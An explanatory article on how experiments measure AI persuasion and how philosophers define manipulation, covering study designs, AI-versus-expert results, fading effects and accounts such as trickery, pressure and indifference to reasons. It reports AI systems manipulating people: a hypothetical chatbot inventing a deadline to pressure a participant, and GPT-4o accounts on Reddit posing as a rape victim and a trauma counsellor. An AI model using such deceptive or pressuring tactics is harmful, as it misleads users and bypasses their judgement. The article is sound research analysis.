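# Opinion Change and Manipulation in Experiments on AI Persuasion

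## What persuasion experiments measure and what manipulation means

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large bodies of text and generate replies to what a user types. Because LLMs can hold a conversation on almost any subject, political scientists, psychologists and AI companies have begun to test how well these models change people's minds. Most of these tests report how far people's stated opinions move after they read a model's message or talk with it. However, much of the public worry about AI and opinion concerns manipulation, which philosophers who write about it mostly consider a way of influencing someone, regardless of how much that person's opinion changes. An experiment can therefore measure opinion change precisely without establishing whether anyone was manipulated.

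### A typical experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments of the usual kind, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers recruited participants through a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant first passed a short writing test and answered questions about personal details such as age and education. The software then picked a political issue at random and showed three statements about it. The participant rated their agreement with each statement from 0 to 100 and explained the answer in a text box.

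The participant then exchanges messages with a model that has been instructed to persuade them of a fixed position on the issue. The conversation lasts two to ten turns. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards the participant rates the same statements again, gives reasons for any change, answers questions about the conversation and reads an explanation of the study.

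Other participants, chosen by the same random draw, answer the questions without having a persuasive conversation. They form the control group, and the result depends on them. People change their answers for many reasons that have nothing to do with a chatbot: they have second thoughts, or writing out their reasons makes them less sure, or they put the slider in a slightly different place. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so these accidents should affect both equally. What remains is the effect of the conversation:

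effect = average final rating in the treated group − average final rating in the control group

*Attitude change* is the difference between a person's stated opinion before and after a message, or between treated and control groups, usually on a 0–100 scale. Some studies subtract each person's first rating from the second. Others compare the groups' final ratings, so if the treated group ends at 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 points. Researchers still use the first ratings in the statistical analysis to adjust for differences in people's starting views, which makes the estimate more precise. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, puts the average movement in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues at around 10 points.

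An effect of this kind is measured relative to what the control group did, so effects of the same size can mean different things in different studies. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the control participants also talked with an LLM, but about a neutral subject such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Chatting with a machine therefore cannot by itself explain the effect. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, used a harder comparison, in which control participants turned over information cards that favoured one side. Their result measures what a conversation with the model adds to one-sided reading.

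Studies also differ in their *outcome measure*, the effect on the person that they record at the end, such as a changed belief, a signature or a donation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) sorts outcomes into attitudes, intentions and behaviour. It pools seven studies that compared LLMs with human persuaders. Of the twelve results extracted from them, ten concerned attitudes, one an intention and one behaviour. Two of the ten were participants' judgements of how effective a message was rather than changes of opinion, and the researchers warn that such judgements may overstate real success. Behavioural outcomes have become more common since. The 2026 study of political action recorded whether people signed a petition and whether they gave money, and Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to give up part of their payment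 for a cause, an investment or a trial of a food supplement.

A signature is stronger evidence of influence than a mark on a slider because it commits the person to something. But it is still an outcome measure, showing only that the person acted, which the model could have brought about by good argument or by some other means.

### Persuasion, rational persuasion and manipulation

*Persuasion* is any attempt to change what someone believes, prefers or does through communication. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in this wide sense, to cover both fair and unfair methods. Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, reserves "persuasion" for changing minds with reasons that people can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation. This difference in vocabulary causes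 confusion, because a report that "AI is persuasive" may mean that chatbots argue well, or only that ratings changed.

*Rational persuasion* means persuading someone by giving them reasons and evidence to assess. El-Sayed and colleagues require the facts to be relevant, the reasons sound, the evidence trustworthy, and the listener able to follow the argument. On their view, someone who wins agreement with technical terms that the listener cannot understand has not persuaded rationally, even if every sentence was true. They allow that an appeal to emotion can also be rational persuasion, since emotions can carry information that belongs in a good decision.

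*Manipulation* is influence that subverts or bypasses a person's reasoning. Accounts differ on what this requires, but most of those surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. The entry separates the question of what counts as manipulation from the question of when it is wrong. An experiment could help only with the first question, though its designer needs at least a working answer to that question beforehand.

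Coercion is one of three related ideas that are easy to confuse with manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes it as narrowing a person's choices until the only rational course is the one the coercer wants, usually with the victim's full knowledge. A manipulator leaves the options unchanged and interferes with how the person chooses between them.

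Deception means causing a false belief. Susser and colleagues give the example of someone who, to get a partner to clean the house, lies that the partner's mother is coming to visit. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, as do El-Sayed and colleagues. On both accounts, a person can also manipulate someone without deceiving them, for example by playing on their emotions to get them to do something.

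Nudging means steering people's choices by arranging the setting in which they make them, as when a cafeteria manager puts fruit at eye level. Some nudges seem manipulative and others do not, and philosophers have reached no consensus on what separates them. Susser and colleagues do not consider nutrition labels manipulative, because they help people make an informed decision. They think the cafeteria arrangement plausibly is manipulative, because it relies on a bias and is meant to work without the customer noticing.

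A bad result does not make an influence manipulative either. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who is persuaded by good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal, which harms the child because of an allergy the person had no way of knowing about. Conversely, a trick can get someone to do what is good for them. The European Union's AI Act considers both the method and the harm. Article 5, as quoted in Kong (2025), *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort behaviour by impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, where this leads or is reasonably likely to lead to significant harm. An average shift in ratings bears on only one part of that test, whether people decided differently than they otherwise would have.

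### Two chatbots and one score

Maya and Tom are hypothetical participants in the same experiment. Both give an initial rating of 40 to a proposal to charge drivers for entering the city centre. Maya's chatbot tells her, accurately, that traffic in a comparable city fell by a fifth in the year after a similar charge came in. Tom's chatbot tells him that the council closes its consultation at midnight and will not return to the matter for ten years, so he must decide now. The chatbot has invented the deadline. Both participants give a final rating of 55.

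Maya's and Tom's attitudes both rose by 15 points on the scale. But Maya can examine what she was told. She can ask where the figure comes from, whether the other city is really like hers, and whether she cares about traffic as much as about the cost of driving. Tom has learned nothing about the charge. Even a real deadline would give him only a reason to decide tonight, not a reason to decide in favour. Akbulut and colleagues list this tactic as a manipulative cue called false urgency or scarcity, which means pressing someone into a decision by stressing that time or supply is short. Since the deadline is false, Tom's chatbot has also deceived him.

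Real conversations are seldom this clear-cut. A true statistic can mislead if the chatbot cites the one city where traffic fell and omits four where it did not. Or Maya may have been impressed that there was a figure without considering what it meant, in which case the model offered a reason but she did not respond to it as one. A single conversation can also contain both kinds of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise while shaming the client about their body, and they concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice".

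To tell Maya's case from Tom's, a researcher needs a *process measure*, which is a measure of how the influence worked, such as the tactics used or the reasons the participant responded to. Researchers can count the tactics in the transcript, but they have to infer which reasons the participant responded to, either from what participants report about themselves or from how their answers change when the message changes.

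### Who measures what

Many social scientists measure persuasion by how much people's opinions change. Hölbling and colleagues define it as a deliberate attempt to influence beliefs, attitudes or intentions through communication. Their definition sets no condition on the means, and the studies they pooled also score success without regard to the means. Social psychology does have theories of how persuasion works. One of the best known, the Elaboration Likelihood Model, distinguishes a central route, on which people think through the arguments, from a peripheral route, on which they rely on cues such as the speaker's credibility. Kong similarly proposes that rational persuasion works through slow, deliberate thought and manipulation through fast, automatic thought. The match is loose, however, because a shortcut such as trusting a doctor for being a doctor is often sensible.

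Most philosophers of manipulation look at the process instead, but disagree about which feature of it matters. Some recent work in computer science also defines manipulation by process, though measurement has lagged behind the definitions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that exposes manipulative tactics to users, treats persuasion and manipulation as overlapping but not equivalent, and associates manipulation with hidden intentions and the exploitation of weaknesses in judgement. When Kong reviewed research on persuasion in language technology in 2025, she found no dataset whose labels separated rational persuasion from manipulation. Some tests did look for manipulation in text, but according to *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), they did not check their results against real changes in what people believed.

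Some laboratory researchers now measure both how much people's opinions change and what the model says to them. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They recorded changes in belief and behaviour, and in the policy conversations they also counted how often the model used any of eight manipulative cues. They call the changes in belief and behaviour "persuasive" efficacy rather than "manipulative" efficacy, because a participant who changed sides may have responded to manipulative cues, ordinary arguments or both. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose main result concerns opinion change, also counted the factual claims in the models' messages and checked their accuracy.

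A researcher who has both kinds of measure knows that a chatbot used a certain tactic and that people's opinions changed, but not that the tactic caused the change. Tom might have changed his mind anyway because of something else the chatbot said.

An experiment could separate rational persuasion from manipulation only if it changed, or held fixed, something on which the two differ. Researchers have tried removing the facts from the model's messages, having it argue for false claims as well as true ones, and comparing people with an ideally rational listener. Others have given the model an aim that it hides from the person it talks to, or counted the tactics it uses. Each design relies on a different idea of what makes influence manipulative, so they may lead to different conclusions about the same conversation.

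## The case for measuring how far opinions move

Much of the appeal of measuring outcomes is that researchers can start work without settling what counts as manipulation, a moral question that still divides philosophers. Readers who disagree about whether a chatbot manipulated a donor by playing on the donor's guilt can still agree on how much the donor gave, so they can all use the result.

Outcomes also matter because harm usually depends on them. A campaign that wants to swing a referendum, or a fraudster who wants a bank transfer, succeeds only if people vote or pay in ways they otherwise would not have. A manipulative message that changes nobody's mind does little harm of this kind. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that an attempt that seems to fail can still create doubt, or influence vulnerable people the researchers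 did not test. That is a good reason to test more people and record more outcomes, but the concern is still about influence on people.

### The quantity an experiment estimates

Maya, the hypothetical participant who heard accurate traffic figures, ended the conversation with a rating of 55. The effect of the conversation on her is the difference between 55 and the rating she would have given without it, which nobody can observe. An experiment estimates the average of this difference over many people:

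average treatment effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here Y(1) is the rating a person would give after the conversation, Y(0) is the rating they would give without it, and E is the average over everyone in the study. This quantity is the estimand, the quantity to be estimated. Each participant gives only one of the two ratings, but because chance decides which one, the treated group's average is a fair estimate of E[Y(1)] and the control group's average is a fair estimate of E[Y(0)].

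None of this requires a theory of the mind, because the formula gives the right average whatever went on in Maya's mind. For the same reason, the formula doesn't show what that process was.

Researchers usually report the effect in percentage points, whose meaning depends on how opinion was measured. On a 0–100 rating scale, one percentage point is one point of average rating, so a shift of 10 could mean that everyone moved by 10 or that a fifth of people moved by 50. For a petition, one percentage point is one extra signature per hundred people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) converts answers on a five-point scale to yes or no, so one percentage point is one extra supporter of a policy per hundred people.

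People's opinions differ from one another much more than a short conversation changes them, which makes estimates of the conversation's effect noisy. Adjusting for people's first ratings, the most useful form of covariate adjustment, removes much of this noise without changing the effect being estimated. If first and final ratings correlate at 0.8, the adjustment removes 64% of the variance, so a study needs only about a third as many participants for the same precision.

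Asking people the same question twice may distort their second answer, because they may try to look consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that this worry was largely unfounded and recommended asking twice. However, *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that they relied on six experiments with convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers.

The choice of control matters most when researchers report the effect of one persuader alone. If two persuaders share a control group, it cancels out:

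(AI − control) − (human − control) = AI − human

Comparisons within one experiment are therefore fairly safe. Chen and colleagues assigned some Americans to a 30–60 second video arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, and others to a chatbot arguing the same. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points over a placebo and the four chatbots by 20.3 on average. (The chatbots also had longer to make their case, with a median of seven turns.)

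Comparisons between experiments are riskier. A technical fault spoiled Chen and colleagues' video on the minimum wage, so they used an earlier study's estimate of 9.7 points instead. When they reweighted that study's participants to resemble their own, the estimate fell to 5.9. More fundamentally, scores for systems that differ in how much they interact with people may not be comparable at all, a point that *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) takes from earlier theoretical work by Dehnert and Mongeau.

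### AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), the most demanding comparison with humans so far, reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100. Software then randomly matched them with an AI model, a human persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed a neutral subject. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and afterwards participants rated the proposal again. The researchers instructed the models to persuade with information, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier *Levers of Political Persuasion* experiments.

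The researchers also tried to give the human persuaders a good chance. Besides 132 ordinary online workers, they recruited 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. The last group was 19 professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All the groups except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

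| Human persuaders | Average shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's estimated lead over the debaters was 3.1 to 6.1 points (95% confidence interval). Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% ended up supporting it after talking with an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human, depending on which group the human came from.

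To estimate the effect of each condition, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a model of this form:

final rating = first rating + issue + condition + number of earlier conversations + persuader + participant + error

The condition term gives the persuasive effect. The persuader and participant terms account for the conversations not being independent, since one debater held many of them and one participant could come back for several.

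Forty-three debaters later returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The coaching had no detectable effect on their persuasiveness (a gain of 1.0 point, interval −0.5 to 2.5), and they remained 4.1 points behind the AI.

The researchers closed the gap only by limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Normally the AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With the limits, the estimated difference in effect between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

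Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it can deliver. They used an automated system to extract fact-checkable claims, and found about 37 per conversation for the normal AI and 12 for the slowed one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. When the researchers controlled for the number of claims, they detected no remaining advantage for the AI.

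This is good evidence that volume matters, but the number of claims may not be the whole explanation. Slowing the AI made its messages less dense with claims, but also shorter and later. The coached debaters also fit the pattern poorly. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to their conversations, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of only four or five, yet they did as well as a slowed AI that made twelve. The researchers also leave open why more claims would persuade more. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include something the listener cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

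In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, or with a chatbot about something neutral. The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per participant than the neutral conversation did, and Claude raised 21.3 pence more. More people gave after talking with Claude, and donors also gave larger amounts. However, the canvassers had to type, and the researchers acknowledge that humans may do better or worse by voice or face to face.

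### What the earlier studies found

Older studies had found little difference between AI and human persuaders. Hölbling and colleagues chose their seven studies, with 17,422 participants, from 112 records that they had found by May 2025. To combine results from different scales, they converted each to Hedges' g:

g = (mean outcome with LLM − mean outcome with human) ÷ standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size

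The pooled difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the LLMs' favor (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), so they and the human persuaders were about equally persuasive on average. Because the comparison is with human persuaders rather than an untreated group, a difference near zero does not mean that the LLMs failed to persuade.

Results varied widely between studies. Hölbling and colleagues report an I² of 76%, which means that about three quarters of the variation was beyond what sampling error would produce. The average is therefore a poor guide to what any particular chatbot would do. No single feature of the studies, such as the model or the topic, explained a statistically significant share of the variation. A combined analysis of the features seemed to explain most of it, and found live conversations more persuasive than single messages. But it fitted six numbers to twelve results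 and ranked the GPT-3 family of models above the GPT-4 family. The researchers warn that it may have fitted noise.

Two of them later worked on a system of AI agents that carries out such reviews automatically, described in *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026). Given nearly the same question, the system obtained a pooled g of 0.143, with an interval from 0.059 to 0.226 and even greater variation between results. This estimate favours LLMs, whereas the original was indistinguishable from zero, though they regard the two as close. The system also accepted a wider range of comparison messages and included a study that measured which messages people preferred rather than which ones persuaded them.

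The meta-analysis does not contradict the June 2026 study. It covers models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most of its results come from single messages. Newer models in live conversation could well be more persuasive, although Hölbling and colleagues did not have the data to show that this explains the difference between the two results.

### Pleasing the researcher

A participant who has just spent ten minutes reading arguments for a policy can guess what the researcher hopes to see, and may answer accordingly. Social scientists call this an experimenter demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for it by repeating five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 people and telling a random subset the purpose. Telling them did not change the treatment effects. Even offering people money to answer as the researchers expected had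 no consistent effect.

The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren’t paying attention* (2019) relays the researcher Gaurav Sood's objection that if participants barely read the materials, they will not react to a hypothesis either, so the test shows carelessness rather than honesty.

This reply is weaker against a later experiment on chatbots. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a persuasive chatbot about a policy. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without disclosure, but by only 6.3 points when a card showed participants its instructions, including the position it would argue for. These participants evidently paid attention, and knowing the aim made them less compliant. If people had been changing their ratings to please the researchers, one would expect the card to increase the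 shift or leave it unchanged. The test is imperfect because the card revealed the aim of the campaign behind the chatbot rather than the researchers' hypothesis, and a cooperative participant might have concluded that the researchers wanted to see resistance.

*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review of the evidence in experimental economics, concludes that good design normally deals with the problem. If doubts remain, researchers can estimate how much these effects might have distorted a result.

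### Fading opinions and missing actions

Politeness would also be unlikely to explain a lasting change. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments rated the same proposals again. Most did so about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

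Most of the opinion change that the experiments measure on the day of the conversation is gone within months. The small effect that remains is some evidence that participants weren't merely being polite to the AI. The fading hardly matters for an election held the next morning, but it matters a lot for the claim that AI is reshaping what people believe, unless repeated conversations renew the effect, which nobody has yet tested in this design.

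Researchers who worry that ratings take too little effort to give can measure a behaviour instead and calculate the effect in the same way, as Akbulut and colleagues did. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

But the same study gives reason to doubt the many experiments that record only opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and their co-authors compared 15 combinations of model and instructions, and found that how much a combination increased support for the petitions was almost unrelated to how many signatures it produced (a correlation of 0.05). In the later experiment, they compared eight strategies and again found no clear relationship. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions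 and the worst of the eight for gaining signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but increased signing mainly among people who already did.

With only fifteen conditions, the data are still compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5. The eight strategies also differed little in how many signatures they gained, which makes any relationship hard to detect. Even so, the chatbot that scores highest on a slider may not be the best at getting people to act.

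### Effects outside experiments

If AI persuades this well, its influence should be visible in politics, but *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that it is not. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% of those targeted replied. None of the five covert influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject had gained a real audience.

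Tadepalli's explanation is that participants in experiments have agreed to pay attention and may not hold their views strongly. Simon likewise thinks it is harder to get people's attention than to persuade them once they are listening. He cites an estimate that gives LLMs a modest advantage over traditional methods. It puts the cost of persuading one voter with an LLM at $48–75, including the cost of reaching them, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

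The election result is weak evidence because many things move voters, nobody assigned the advertisements at random, and seeing an advertisement made with AI is different from talking to a chatbot. The reply rate is more informative because it shows how a large effect in an experiment can become a tiny one in a campaign. If every voter who replied moved by 13 points, as in the experiments, a reply rate of 1.7% would produce an average shift of about 0.2 points among all targeted voters. A poll could not detect a shift that small, but the experimental result would still be correct for people who talk to the chatbot.

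Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, weighs the same conflict for the research organisation Forethought and gives more credence to the apparent lack of impact in the world. His best guess is that AI persuasion, broadly understood, falls somewhere between the median person and the median professional. He also objects that a donation of less than a pound is a poor guide to real giving. But one of his own examples supports the opposite view. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view, and the accounts appear to have changed more minds than about 98% of human users. Those people had, however, come to the forum to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves warn that long, attentive conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, so the two sides disagree more about how often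 such conversations will happen than about the experiments.

### Whether these researchers claim to measure manipulation

Experiments on AI persuasion report outcomes almost exclusively, according to Hölbling and colleagues, who ask for studies of the psychological processes behind them. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, report how far ratings moved and how much people gave, and conclude that AI is more persuasive than experts in text. They also asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up, but the answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

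Researchers tend to mention manipulation when they explain why their results matter. Chen and colleagues measured support for two policies, then warned that whoever controls persuasive models could manipulate public opinion. The fear is reasonable, but their experiments did not test it. The broad sense of "persuasion" makes opinion change and manipulation easier to confuse. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) adopts this sense partly because a person or AI system told to change someone's opinion is likely to mix rational and manipulative strategies. Linch's definition explicitly includes manipulation and deception, so a reader could take his survey of opinion-change experiments as evidence about both.

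Readers can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a shift in opinion came from persuasion rather than manipulation. Simon cites average shifts in opinion as evidence that AI persuades, despite his narrower definition of persuasion, but those shifts are equally compatible with manipulation. On the Reddit forum, the accounts posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor, and we can't tell from a count of changed minds how many changed because of those lies.

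Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured opinion change and also asked participants how manipulative the conversation had seemed. People who had seen the chatbot's instructions changed their opinions about half as much as the others, yet rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale than people who had seen only a label saying that the chatbot was AI. Opinion change alone would suggest that the chatbot manipulated the informed group less. That may be true, since its aim was no longer hidden from them, but they found the conversation more manipulative.

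## The case that manipulation lies in how influence works

Most philosophers who write about manipulation judge an influence by how it works, not by how much it changes someone's opinion, so they would see no conflict between Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's two results.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an imaginary case. Tonya has made up her own mind to leave an abusive partner but feels tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to keep her to her decision. He may well have done the right thing on balance, yet it seems it would have been better to help her in some other way. The outcome would have been the same, so it can't explain why. Medical ethics relies on a similar idea. Accounts of informed consent often require that nobody has manipulated the patient into agreeing, and a good recovery does not make up for manipulation.

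People can also be manipulated into true beliefs. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, uses the example of Shakespeare's Othello, whom Iago tricks into believing that his wife, Desdemona, is unfaithful. If she really had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would have been true, but he could still have complained about how he was led to it. Checking whether people hold accurate beliefs after a conversation would therefore miss some manipulation.

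### Bypassing or distorting reason

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulating a person "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Others say more simply that manipulation bypasses reason. The best case for this view is subliminal advertising as people imagine it. If a message too brief to notice could make people buy a drink, it would plainly manipulate them, and the obvious explanation is that they never had a chance to think about it.

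Taken that literally, the account misses most everyday manipulation, since someone who gives in to nagging or guilt is still thinking. A defender could broaden it to cover any influence that brings something non-rational into a person's deliberation, but that would include too much. A smart outfit at a job interview is almost no evidence of what the candidate is like from day to day, yet it would be odd to call dressing up manipulative. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that people often take a credible speaker's word without deliberating, and this is seldom manipulation either. The defender could also count some emotional appeals as rational, but would then have to say which ones, which is what the account was supposed to explain.

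More recent versions hold that manipulation spoils reasoning rather than avoiding it. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator exploits a person's ability to act on reasons to make them do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. This handles Tonya's case well. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the verdict depends on which of the many meanings of "reason" we choose. If a chatbot gives Maya, the driver from the first section, the best traffic figures available and they later turn out to be wrong, it has helped her respond to the evidence she had but not to the facts.

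### Trickery

In his 1996 account, Robert Noggle starts from the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions can each fall short of an ideal in their own way. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if too much of it goes to something less relevant to the choice at hand. He defines manipulative action as the attempt to make someone's mental states fall short of these ideals. The standard example is Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and unjustified rage.

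This account deals with emotion better than the last one, because under it, frightening someone is acceptable if the danger warrants the fear. It also explains how a speaker can manipulate with true statements, for instance by describing one burglary after another until the listener can think of nothing else.

Defenders of this view disagree about whose standard decides. Noggle, in 1996, and Claudia Mills held that a manipulator tries to induce a mental state that the manipulator regards as faulty, or offers a reason that the manipulator regards as bad. Jason Hanna argues that the state must actually be faulty. A campaigner who sincerely but wrongly believes that a harmless additive causes cancer, and who frightens people about it, could be a manipulator on Hanna's version but not on Noggle's. The choice matters for chatbots because it is much easier to establish that a claim is false than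 to establish what a language model regards as false.

The usual counterexamples are nagging, charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. A teenager who nags for a new phone may wear a parent down without causing any false belief or misplaced emotion.

Anne Barnhill adds a condition about the target's self-interest. On her definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes, manipulation is directly influencing someone so that their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals in ways that are "typically not in her self-interest" or are likely not in her self-interest in the present context. This condition helps distinguish a swindler from a friend who exaggerates a nervous speaker's talent to get her on stage. Both lead someone to believe more than the evidence supports, but only the swindler's victim is likely to be worse off as a result.

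Barnhill's self-interest condition has difficulty with manipulation that helps its target. Irving's tactic served Tonya's interests, and it still seems manipulative. Barnhill's word "typically" partly addresses this, because a tactic that is usually bad for people can still be good for Tonya. But then we need to know which class of cases determines what is typical. The condition would also be awkward to apply to the charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. If self-interest means keeping one's money, every donation that participants made to Save the Children went against it, however honest the appeal. The other half of the definition, the faulty belief or emotion, would then be what separates honest appeals from manipulative ones.

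### Pressure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who is not convinced that a drug is best but takes it because the physician has made clear that a refusal would be upsetting. The physician has made refusal awkward, without persuading the patient or making refusal impossible. Faden, Beauchamp and King place manipulation here, between rational persuasion and coercion. This view readily fits nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, which are hard to explain on the trickery account.

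Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him, so manipulation doesn't require pressure. Most defenders of the pressure account claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation among several. That leads to an either-or definition, such as Joel Rudinow's, on which manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Such definitions cover more cases but don't explain what the cases have in common.

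In 2025 Noggle proposed an answer, the Mistake Account, which holds that trickery and pressure both lead people into mistakes. Trickery leads them to adopt a faulty mental state, and pressure leads them to act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether pressure works that way. The physician's case gives reason to doubt it, since a patient who takes a harmless pill to stay on good terms with the doctor may be choosing sensibly.

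Others have given up on defining manipulation. Shlomo Cohen treats it as a cluster concept, meaning that cases resemble clear examples to varying degrees and no single feature is essential. If Cohen is right, an experimenter should ask how manipulative a message is and should not expect a sharp line between manipulative messages and the rest.

### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They consider an influence covert if people are not conscious of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting their decision. They also require the influence to succeed, so if the target sees through it, it is only attempted manipulation.

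The best argument for this view, made by its critic Klenk in *(Online) Manipulation*, is that it distinguishes manipulation from both persuasion and coercion, because persuaders and coercers work in the open. A robber's threat, for example, works only if the victim understands it. The view also explains why people worry about systems that know a lot about their users and can steer them without their noticing.

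Klenk counters it with an example from Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Nothing about this is hidden, yet most people would call it a manipulative guilt trip. In a nastier example from Moti Gorin, two colleagues are competing for a promotion. One of them, making no secret of the plan, keeps drinking in front of the other, a recovering alcoholic, to bring on a relapse.

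Janice's father makes no secret of what he wants, so his case also counts against the reply that only the manipulator's intention, not the influence itself, must be hidden. It is also unclear what must stay hidden, which could be the influence, the mechanism, the intended result or the fact that a machine wrote the message. Klenk notes that the last reading would make any undisclosed AI-generated influence manipulative. That would include every conversation with a persuasive AI in the contest against debaters and canvassers, where nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

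Klenk also has a moral objection. If manipulation ends as soon as the target notices it, the natural remedy is to train people to be more alert, which shifts the burden from the manipulator to the victim.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own proposal is that manipulation depends on why the speaker chose a particular method. A manipulator wants to have an effect and doesn't choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the other person. Klenk first called this carelessness but later changed the term to indifference because, as *Rethinking Manipulation* explains, "carelessness" suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care.

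A political campaign might use pictures of foreign-looking people because stirring up xenophobia works well. The campaigners need not want voters to believe anything false. They would presumably use a sound argument if it worked better. On this account, they are manipulative because they are willing to use whatever works. The account covers both trickery and pressure with a single idea. It also explains why the same words can be manipulative from one speaker and not from another. "You promised to give it to me!" may be a fair reminder or part of a guilt trip, and Klenk doubts that anyone could tell which from the sentence alone.

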